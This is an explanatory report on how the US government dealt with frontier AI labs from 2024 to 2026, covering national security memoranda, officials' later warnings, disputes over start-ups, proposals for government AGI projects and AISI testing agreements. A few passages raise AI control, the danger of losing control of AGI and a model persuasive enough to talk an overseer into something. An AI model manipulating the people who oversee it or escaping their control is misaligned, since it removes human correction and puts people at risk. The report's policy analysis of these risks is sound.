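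Trump kept many of the aims and reissued several of the tasks. He gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies, and 90 days to plan secure computing centres. He was more specific than Biden about protecting the labs. He required agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and allowed them to help those companies vet staff, secure data centres and stop distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The repetition suggests that the earlier orders had not solved these problems, though new presidents also tend to replace working orders with their own versions.

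*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate essays on the new memorandum by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affected national security agencies. Nguyen pointed to a large change in testing. Biden had sent frontier models to AISI, a civilian body that companies dealt with voluntarily, while Trump brought testing inside the national security agencies and made proof of reliability a condition of the agencies' contracts. Trump did not address his orders to the Commerce Department, AISI's parent.

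Trump's limits on the government's own use of AI were less specific than Biden's. He forbade the agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and ordered a new policy within 90 days, but the public text has no list of banned uses like Biden's and does not mention nuclear weapons. The privacy group EPIC accused him of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

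Contracts can require tests only from companies that want to sell to the government, so officials still had to ask for tests of other models. Trump had set up a voluntary arrangement by executive order three days earlier, which let labs submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, MeriTalk reported.

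## Warnings on leaving office and the critics' replies, 2024–2025

When Sullivan and Buchanan left government in January 2025, 28 of the memorandum's 30 published deadlines had not yet passed. Both men kept arguing for the policy in interviews and described private control of AI in broader terms than they had in October.

### Sullivan's parting warning

With three days left in the job, Sullivan called reporters at Axios to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether the United States or China came out ahead. He said that if the United States handled AI badly, many more people could get extremely powerful weapons and large numbers of workers could lose their jobs.

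The article is more alarming than the words it quotes from Sullivan. The reporters were paraphrasing him when they wrote of private companies "with the power of nation-states" and of "potentially God-like powers". Sullivan said he was not "an AI doomer" and thought the country could enjoy AI's benefits if it managed the risks.

He did go further on one point than he had in October, when he described a "healthy tension" between relying on the companies and guarding against them, which honest officials could manage. Now he said there would have to be "a new model of relationship" because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor". It might consist of regulation and some government support, or of something more ambitious. He warned Trump's incoming team but offered no proposal, saying that some of the smartest people he knew were still working on the answer and that he hoped to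 work on it himself in the private sector.

The Biden administration may have feared losing the AI race to China more than private control of AI. According to Axios, Biden's senior aides said privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning, and that nothing else mattered. If so, they would have minded private control less as long as the companies stayed ahead and kept their secrets. Sullivan still wanted Trump to seek a global AI framework with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

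### What Pentagon money used to buy

On Klein's New York Times podcast in March 2025, Buchanan said that AI was the first revolutionary technology "not funded by the Department of Defense, basically". His list of earlier ones included the microprocessor and large-scale aviation, which fit poorly because Intel and the Wright brothers started without military funding. He also expected something close to AGI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's term.

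Buchanan was more persuasive when he returned to his argument that federal funding had given the government understanding and influence. With AI, he said, the government has neither "by default". The qualification matters because the government can hire people who understand the models, and Congress can pass laws about them.

Klein asked how vulnerable the labs were to spies. People at the companies had told him they knew they had a problem, but working in a truly secure way was annoying. Buchanan sympathised, having spent four years in a secure room where he could not bring a phone, but he worried that hackers might steal a model and that engineers might give away valuable methods in conversation. At the right San Francisco house party, he said, people "are talking to some degree about the techniques they use".

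Talk of this kind is harder to stop than hacking. A rival that learns a better training method can build its own model without stealing any weights, and no computer system will record the loss. An engineer with a security clearance could go to prison for describing a secret weapons method at a party, while a lab engineer who described a training method there would be breaking an employment contract and perhaps trade-secret law. The lab might never find out.

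Buchanan blamed this weakness on private development, because the technology had arrived without the government's usual security requirements. He is probably right about the parties, but government ownership does not guarantee protection against spies. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

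### Sullivan and Buchanan as private citizens

By August 2025 Sullivan was a professor at Harvard. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI was the first technology he could think of that had such profound uses in national security but that the government "really had very little to do with". This made him uncomfortable as someone who thinks about government policy, and the wide range of forecasts added to his discomfort.

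Despite his discomfort, he did not call for strict rules. He said it was very hard to be confident about the right standards when nobody knew where the technology was going or how fast. He wanted officials to develop rules and tools in advance for Congress or the president to use when necessary, and to decide when to use them through "careful dialogue between Washington and Silicon Valley and the rest of the country". His general test was to identify a specific risk or opportunity, ask whether the government could do something useful about it, and act only if it could.

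Sullivan was firmer about where companies should train their models. Trump had recently announced AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Sullivan supported selling chips to both countries if they met high security standards, but he wanted to limit the number and did not want companies to train frontier models there. He said the United States had depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for computing power. An administration could enforce a limit on chip sales through export licences, without owning a lab or regulating what its models could do.

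Sullivan also thought that Trump's AI Action Plan, published the previous month, reflected a good deal of agreement between the parties. His main objection was that Trump was letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, which undermined the plan's aim of denying China advanced computing power.

Buchanan spent more time on the government's failure to use what the companies had built. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the relationship between the public and private sectors was "the most fascinating question of the moment", and that Biden's team had only just begun to deal with it. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French introduced in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun much of Europe in the Second. He said a lead in computing power gave the United States time, but the country would get "zero points" if it wasted it.

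Buchanan thought the armed forces and spy agencies needed a "Rickover of AI", after Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the development of the Navy's nuclear-powered submarines. Rickover was famous for supervising his contractors closely, which he could do because the Navy was paying for the reactors and he knew a great deal about them. An official in the same role for AI would be buying a product that companies had designed for other customers. Buchanan also worried that the government was losing the people it would need. He regretted the firing of the NSA's Vinh Nguyen, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had ever worked with.

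A year later Sullivan was concentrating on the race with China. At a Harvard forum on October 5, 2026, he put the American lead in frontier AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He said China made only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to machines brought its effective share closer to 40%. American export controls were the strongest power Biden's officials had used over AI, but if those figures are right, Chinese developers got far more computing power by getting around the controls than from China's own factories.

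Sullivan told the forum that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which both countries were so intent on winning that neither took steps to make AI safe. He thought Americans' growing scepticism about AI was logical, because the people building it had warned that it could destroy jobs and even cause human extinction. He said politicians should offer the public a concrete plan with guardrails, which he argued, as he had in 2024, could help speed innovation. He did not think China was ready to agree on "pacing the frontier", but he expected the two governments to negotiate eventually.

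Sullivan also disagreed with Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had argued that any killer robot should be American instead of Chinese. Sullivan said he saw no difference between the two. In 2024 he had mostly warned about what might happen if the American government was slow to use the companies' inventions, but his disagreement with Cruz concerned a danger that would remain even if the government fully controlled them.

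### Andreessen's accusation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought Biden's officials wanted too much control over AI. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff in May 2024. In December, on a podcast hosted by the journalist Bari Weiss, Andreessen called the meetings "absolutely horrifying". The meetings played a key role in his decision to endorse Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). In another interview, part of which Klein later played on his podcast, Andreessen said the staff had told him and Horowitz that in a second Biden term AI would be "only a function of two or three large companies", the government would "directly regulate and control those companies", and there would be no start-ups.

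If he was right, officials who said publicly that AI was outside government control were privately planning to control it by choosing a few companies and shutting out the rest.

Andreessen and Horowitz had given a milder account two months after the meetings, when they explained their support for Trump in a July 2024 podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen 2024). The technology blog Techdirt later quoted it at length in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Horowitz said they had met Sullivan, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, but had failed to get a meeting with Biden. He complained that the White House thought it knew that start-ups would not be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". He was describing a forecast about who could afford to build frontier models, not a plan to forbid anyone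 from trying.

Sullivan told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. Andreessen had argued that a national security adviser should think about opportunities as well as dangers, and should want the world's AI applications to run on American technology. Sullivan thought this was "actually a very fair point".

Klein played Buchanan the recording about "two or three large companies" and asked whether it matched his own conversation with Andreessen. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competition. He did not repeat or directly deny the quoted words, but pointed to the administration's record, which he thought clearly showed it wanted a dynamic market.

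The record mostly supports him:

- In his October 2023 executive order, Biden told agencies to promote competition in AI, to address risks from concentrated control of chips, computing power and data, and to help small businesses.
- The White House budget office told agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of suppliers.
- Biden's reporting duty applied only to developers of extremely large models and owners of extremely large computing clusters, so almost every start-up was exempt.
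- In July 2024 the Commerce Department found that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting open-weight models.

The July 2024 finding is the hardest to reconcile with Andreessen's story. He recalled officials saying that the days when people could start companies and "release code on the internet" were over. Two months later, the administration advised against restricting even the release of powerful models' weights, though it wanted to keep monitoring the risks. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry in January 2024 into the large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is an independent agency, so the inquiry is weaker evidence of what the White House wanted.

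Public documents can't show what somebody said in a private meeting about a second term that never happened. In the recording that Klein played, Andreessen did not name the officials who had told him this, and no recording or official notes of the meeting have appeared. The three men may have been remembering different conversations. Buchanan and Sullivan were defending their own conduct. Andreessen also had a lot at stake, since his firm invests in start-ups and he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* in The Free Press. Weiss founded The Free Press, and its editors disclosed that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors.

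Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also disputed the story, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. His denial is weak evidence, because OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three favoured companies.

The most likely explanation seems to be a misunderstanding. Buchanan told Klein that scaling laws pushed the industry towards big companies, and that the administration had in many respects pushed the other way. If an official told Andreessen that only a few companies would be able to afford frontier models, and that the government would have to watch them closely, Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, could easily have thought the official was describing what the government wanted. But this is a guess, and it requires Andreessen to have badly misremembered some very specific statements.

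Horowitz and Andreessen also reportedly said they had learned of plans to classify progress in AI, as the government had once classified parts of physics. An interviewer raised this account with Horowitz in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). An official may well have mentioned the comparison, but the administration would almost certainly have needed a new law from Congress to carry out such a plan, because the rule that makes private discoveries "born secret" covers only atomic energy.

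The accusation returned in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, pointed to a clip from the Weiss podcast in which Andreessen said AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". Sacks said the officials responsible now worked for Anthropic, according to the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026). A job taken after leaving the White House is not evidence of what anyone said there in May 2024, though it may be a fair reason to ask about those officials' loyalties.

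### Was the government the industry's helper?

Researchers at the AI Now Institute wrote that, under both Biden and Trump, the government had made itself the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI, pushing American companies ahead of their competitors through investment, presidential powers and a failure to regulate. They cited Buchanan's interview with Klein as evidence. If they were right, "outside government control" is misleading, because it suggests that officials were only observing the companies when they were helping them.

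Sullivan's claim that the government had very little to do with AI is hard to defend, and the critics have good evidence against it. Biden limited the chips that Chinese competitors could buy, and Klein observed that the AI companies wanted these controls while the chipmakers did not. The labs had asked for help getting electricity, and in his last week or so in office Biden signed an order to speed up the construction of data centres and the power supplies they needed. He had also subsidised chip factories and told spy agencies to pay more attention to threats against the labs.

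But a government can help an industry without controlling it. American railways, Buchanan's favourite comparison, are a good example. Congress gave railway companies well over 100 million acres of public land between 1850 and 1871, but it did not set up a federal commission to oversee their rates until 1887, though farmers complained about high charges in the years between. AI Now showed that the government was deeply involved in the AI industry's growth, but officials had little say over what the labs built or released.

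The criticism is most damaging if the government gave its help without asking for much in return. Companies that want public land, faster permits and protection from foreign rivals have a reason to accept conditions such as independent security inspections. Biden's data-centre order did require companies that built on federal sites to follow security standards for the model weights they kept there, but it came too late for his officials to enforce.

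AI Now also argued that talk of AGI served the companies by attracting investors and giving governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems were already affecting people's lives. It doubted that AGI was near, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. It also compared the excitement to the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s. The government's scramble to use Anthropic's Mythos suggests that AI Now underestimated what the models could do. But its point about excuses does not depend on those doubts, because a politician can put off dealing with present harms by talking about future ones, even if the future ones are real.

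Andreessen and AI Now both thought Biden's policies favoured a few very large companies, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Buchanan would have replied that the cost of computing power favoured those companies whatever the government did.

### Did the measures match the warning?

Klein found Buchanan's position odd. People in AI policy kept telling him that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away, but when he asked what to do about it, things got "a little hazy". Biden's measures on the labs were almost all voluntary, so Klein asked whether the policy debate was about more than tone. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, written by a former colleague of Klein's in response to the interview, raised much the same question.

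Buchanan replied that officials should be humble. He said they could see from the trends that powerful AI was coming soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He argued that export controls were worth adopting early because they would be useful in almost any future. Beyond export controls, he said, Biden's team had set up institutions such as AISI, and the next administration would have to decide whether to make the voluntary arrangements mandatory.

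This defence works well for rules about what models may do. In 2024 nobody knew which abilities would turn out to be dangerous, and a bad rule might have been hard to remove. Klein's own example was nuclear power, which its supporters believe regulators nearly stifled after a few frightening accidents. The example also suggests that legislators who wait until after an accident to prepare rules may write worse ones.

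The less officials knew about where AI was going, the more they needed regular information from the labs, so humility was a poor reason not to seek it. Providing it also took little work. Buchanan said that some chief executives estimated that sharing their safety test results had taken one day of an employee's time. The administration did require the labs to share these results, so it was not relying wholly on promises. But it did not propose the permanent reporting rule until September 2024, and AISI had no law of its own to protect it. Sullivan later recommended that the government have tools ready for when it needed them, but the next administration could easily discard the ones his had left.

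Biden's officials also had political reasons for moving cautiously. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023 and were already attacking the reporting duty as illegal. When Klein asked about plans for workers who lost their jobs to AI, Buchanan said any serious response would need Congress, which "was just not in the cards". A licensing system for frontier models would probably also have needed legislation that Congress wouldn't pass.

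The measures fell furthest short of the warning on the labs' security. Officials could know that model weights were already worth stealing without predicting AGI, and the government had decades of experience in protecting valuable secrets. Buchanan told Klein that he worried about both hacking and loose talk. Yet the memorandum mainly offered the labs help. Buchanan explained that Biden had signed it in October 2024, so there "wasn't a ton of time for us to build on that", but the labs had promised to protect their unreleased weights 15 months before the signing.

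## Proposals for a government-led or government-secured AI project

Sullivan left office without saying what "new model of relationship" the state and the labs should have. Others had been proposing answers since mid-2024, ranging from secret research on enemy AI to outright nationalisation. Their plans differed over who would own, pay for and protect the models, and who would decide how to use them.

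### Threats that companies have no reason to study

The plan that required the least from the government came from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, in December 2024. The historian Philip Zelikow wrote it with three others, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, who had worked on technology in Biden's White House before becoming head of the RAND Corporation. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argued that the government had two jobs. One was to check whether somebody could misuse a company's product, as AISI was starting to do. The other was to find out what a hostile state could do with its own model, designed to cause harm and perhaps trained on military or police data that no company has.

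Labs are unlikely to do the second job unprompted. It would probably make no money, it is unrelated to their products, and they lack the secret intelligence it requires. It is also dangerous, because researchers would have to deliberately develop models capable of terrible harm, much as vaccine scientists sometimes have to grow the germs they want to protect against. Zelikow and colleagues therefore wanted the government to regulate the safety of this work, as it does for the most hazardous biological research.

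Companies would still own their commercial models and raise most of the money. The government would choose which threats to study and pay for the work through contracts long enough to justify the investment. In return for government support, companies might accept duties like those of the railways, which had to serve all customers fairly. Buchanan and Collins later proposed a similar exchange in their "grand bargain".

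Zelikow told an interviewer for the Hoover Institution that the government had to draw on the companies' computers, skills and capital without relying mostly on taxpayers' money or government hiring. He cited the aerospace industry as a precedent because it depended mainly on government contracts for about its first generation. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the government could shape aerospace as its main customer, which it is not for AI.

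The four men compared their plan to a base camp. They wanted the government to first build the ability to judge the worst dangers, and later decide whether to sponsor a push to the "summit", meaning AGI.

### Government protection for private labs

A second option was to leave the labs in private hands but guard them like weapons laboratories. RAND researchers had described five levels of security for model weights, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the most capable states even when theft is their top priority. Zelikow and colleagues quoted RAND's conclusion that this level "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

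Governments know how to vet people, secure buildings and catch spies. Under this option, they would do more of this work for the labs, while the companies would still own the models and decide who could use them. Trump moved in this direction in June 2026, when he allowed agencies to help "willing" companies with vetting and data-centre security.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department, thought the need for such a project was urgent. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China's spies had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They had interviewed more than 100 people, including lab staff, former special forces soldiers and former intelligence officers. Outsiders cannot check the claim because most of the sources were anonymous and parts of the published text were blacked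 out. The public cases they cited, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese firms, show that some thefts succeeded, but not that spies had got into every lab.

Their more practical findings are easier to believe. Security specialists told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could shut down a multibillion-dollar data centre for six months, and that preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other defences are much more expensive. For instance, builders have to keep servers away from the outer walls so that spies can't read the computers' activity from their electromagnetic emissions. Several teams had looked at whether they could bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard, and had tentatively concluded that they couldn't.

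Harris and Harris also pointed out that, under American law, US intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies. China's agencies do, so the Chinese government might know more than the US government about a lab's latest advances. Dozens of people in the labs and in government told them that some labs filtered what officials learned by sending them to policy staff. Harris and Harris wanted officials to be able to talk directly to the researchers. The government could arrange this without owning or running anything, although it would need to protect researchers who spoke up from retaliation by their employers.

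### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its report, which the commissioners approved unanimously as a whole.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* suggested two measures to support an AGI programme. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI purchases a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for government orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders first, so a chip or electrical transformer for the programme would come ahead of commercial orders and most military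 ones.

The recommendation did not specify who would own the finished system, protect it or decide how to use it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were also "contracts with industry" (Axios, *US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Both projects did rely on contracts, but the Army also owned the Manhattan Project's plants.

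The commissioners were more precise about ownership when they wrote about drones. Their *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a government-owned drone factory that a contractor would run, as DuPont had run the reactors at Hanford. They also put one recommendation on technological competition with China in a classified annex.

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. That is a reason to want the United States to build AGI first, but it does not help if nobody can control the system. He also thought Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, which is a sensible attitude for a military planner but not evidence that China was running a similar programme.

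### A project under the Energy Department

Harris and Harris described what such a project might look like, but did not say the government should necessarily start one. The project would aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. After talking to officials in dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that the Energy Department should probably oversee it, because the department already knew about supercomputers, power supplies and nuclear security.

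Most of the specialists consulted did not think the government could run frontier research day to day. The labs would therefore do the research in a public-private partnership. Officials would supervise the work, watching security, control of the AI and the chain of command especially closely.

Investors would keep paying to make the models more capable. In exchange, they would receive profits from any models the project considered safe to sell. If labs merged, each one's share of the revenue might depend on its market value at the time. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little incentive to fund. Harris and Harris admitted that this plan could let the biggest companies shape the rules in their favour.

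The proposed rules on who could use the AI were based partly on those for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve any major decision independently, and the project would need the power to halt development after a serious security breach. If a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone, in case it talked that person into something.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

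OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote a memo criticising its security. That June, in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

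He did not think the government would have to buy the labs. It might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with the labs and the cloud companies. The government would control military uses, and companies could develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period was over, much as Boeing built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

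Aschenbrenner described this as more a forecast than a recommendation, though he also thought it was the only sane option. He compared it to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from minimizing COVID-19 to shutting down the country within weeks. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. The government first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 and did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941, more than two years after Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible.

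*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that a powerful technology need not end up in a government project, and gives electricity as an example. Modern weapons depend on it, yet private inventors and companies developed it and the armed forces buy it. One reader replied in a comment that superintelligence would cost more, need more secrecy and give its owner more power. The reply has some force, because an AI system, unlike a country's electricity industry, can be stolen by copying files.

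By December 2026, the US government had become much more involved in AI, as Aschenbrenner had predicted, but not yet in the form he had predicted. The labs were still separate companies, and private investors, not Congress, were paying for the enormous data centres he had expected.

### Public shares and nationalisation

In June 2026 the discussion moved from security to ownership. On the day he rescinded Biden's memorandum, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that one idea was a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted the public to own half of each large AI company.

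Some of each party's usual supporters opposed the idea. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), accused Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for calling Democrats socialists and then giving the government shares in private companies. Others thought shares were not enough. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that could not be left to oligarchs.

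The main options compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who owns the models | Who pays | Who protects them | Who decides their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat research (Zelikow and colleagues) | Companies | Investors; the government buys defence work | Companies, with government help | Companies, except in defence work |
| Government protection for labs | Companies | Investors; the government helps with security | Companies and government | Companies |
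| Public shareholding (Trump, Sanders) | Companies, with the public as part-owner | Mainly investors | Companies | Company boards |
| AGI programme (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission) | Unspecified | Congress, through contracts | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Energy Department project (Harris and Harris) | A public-private partnership | Investors; the government funds security and oversight | Government and companies | A chain of command answering to elected officials |
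| Merged project (Aschenbrenner) | Contractors or a joint venture | Mainly Congress | Government | Government, with civilian uses left to companies later |
| Full nationalisation | Government | Government | Government | Government |

More public ownership does not always mean more public control. A government that owned half of a lab might have less say over a dangerous model than one that owned no shares but whose approval the lab needed for every major decision.

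### Would a national project provoke China?

In March 2025 Schmidt wrote another paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI because it depends on rivals letting the United States win.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought rivals would not accept an American project to build AI that could dominate every other country. If China believed such a project was about to succeed, it could hack the project, sabotage its computers or, in the end, bomb its data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the government to treat frontier AI as an urgent security priority, according to the Daily Caller News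 Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. Schmidt's two papers are compatible, since a government can study enemy AI without announcing a race to AGI.

Harris and Harris agreed that secrecy was hopeless. Everyone they asked thought the project's electricity use would reveal it, and they expected China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. But they argued that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke the same attacks and have less protection against them. They said China could steal the lab's model, sabotage its computers and finish the work itself.

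This answer is good if a company is already close to superintelligence, but weaker at an earlier stage, when Chinese officials would have to guess whether the company was building a weapon or an office assistant. They would have little doubt about the purpose of a programme that Congress had funded to win a race. Harris and Harris also wanted American agencies to actively delay China's progress, which they admitted could escalate the conflict.

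One difficulty with the theory of mutual sabotage is that a government might attack too early or too late. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show how capable the model inside has become, whereas during the Cold War each side could count the other's missile silos from space.

### Power in a few hands

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rested partly on distrust of the labs' chief executives. He thought it reckless to let a businessman command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He argued that elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American armed forces under control, whereas OpenAI's unusual governance collapsed in its first test, when the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

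But many of the safeguards he listed depend on a government needing large numbers of people to carry out its orders. Generals and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a president or an appointee might need the cooperation of very few people. Harris and Harris warned that a political appointee who happened to oversee a superintelligence project could have more power than any leader in history.

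Merging the labs would remove some existing checks. Now, a researcher who thinks one lab is reckless can join another, and customers and officials can compare several companies' models. A thief who broke into a single national project could also take everything at once. But competing labs have a reason to hurry, while a single project could pause to fix a fault without losing customers to a domestic rival.

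Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the government should start such a project, but suggested ways to make one safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could refuse permission to train a new model. Technical staff as well as managers could trigger an emergency pause, and a staff member who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously. She modeled her proposal for urgent warnings on CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

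Such a board would have the most difficulty restraining a president who wanted to go faster. Congress could try to protect the board's members from dismissal, but in recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do that for officials who carry out executive functions.

### Competition, cost and foreign staff

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed every kind of government ownership. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguished "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies outright, from a "soft" kind based on shares or profit-sharing. He argued that officials would choose which firms to support and which technical ideas to pursue, whereas competing firms try many approaches and discover what works. He preferred broad taxes and rules that apply to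 everyone.

The history of microchips supports his argument, since none of the armed forces' own programmes produced the integrated circuit. It is less persuasive about spies and hostile AI, because markets reward useful products and nobody earns much by studying an enemy's weapons. He also treated profit-sharing and control as similar dangers, although a government could collect a share of profits without deciding what anyone researches.

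Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Harris and Harris noted that the biggest technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. In 2026, just four companies planned to spend more than twice as much. Harris and Harris suspected that Congress would find the money only once AI was plainly a weapon of mass destruction, when it would be too late to build a secure project. They also wanted funding that did not expire each year, which Congress dislikes granting because it loses leverage.

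Staffing may be even harder. Harris and Harris wrote that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs were Chinese citizens, whom China's government could pressure through their families. Excluding them would slow the work, and some might join a competitor abroad. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice and relied heavily on foreign-born scientists. Most were loyal, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

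Harris and Harris suggested using private firms for background checks, because official security clearances take too long. Aschenbrenner expected constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, which people who can choose between several very well-paid jobs might not accept. Zelikow and colleagues thought enough of these researchers would have to believe the project made many countries safer, not just one, and they wanted Britain and other allies to take part. American export rules on weapons technology could hinder allied participation, because they were written to stop information from crossing borders.

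### What the law allows

The president could do some of this without a new law. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and fill them first, and can direct scarce goods to defence uses. Zelikow and colleagues thought this would let the government take over chip production at companies such as Nvidia, or pool several companies' computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that a president who claimed all the suitable chips could in effect ban frontier training outside the government's project. She added that experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

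Zelikow and colleagues also believed that Title III, which covers moving new technology from commercial research into defence, could force companies to join their partnership. That is a generous reading, since Title III is mainly a power to spend money on purchases, loans and similar help. Title I has limits too, because Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform. A lab might refuse an order for a model designed to cause harm by arguing that it doesn't sell such models.

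The Defense Production Act does not let the president confiscate a lab. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

Contracts are legally safer, but they require the company's consent and usually cover only what the government buys. An agency could demand tight security for its own copy of a model but have no say over the version the lab sells to everyone else.

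Shares bring income and perhaps votes, but they do not automatically give officials a say in research. The government took about a tenth of Intel in August 2025 but got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. RCA, by contrast, had let an official attend its board meetings. Owning shares could also make the government less willing to regulate a company, because it profits when the company sells more.

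Only Congress could clearly authorise a licensing system, a compulsory merger or full nationalisation. If the government took the AI labs, the Constitution would require it to pay their owners a fair price. Congress had a much easier task when it created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, because the government already owned the reactors, the laboratories and the bombs.

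## Government testing and defence contracts in practice, 2024–2025

While others were proposing national projects, officials got access to frontier models by asking the companies for it. On August 29, 2024, two months before Biden's memorandum, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let AISI examine their models. Over the next 16 months, government testers tested several of them for dangerous abilities, and the Pentagon began buying them.

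### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave AISI access to "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. AISI planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

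The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST announced no power to delay a release, no minimum testing time, and no right to a copy of the model weights or to information about planned training. The word "major" also left room for a lab to decide that a new model did not count.

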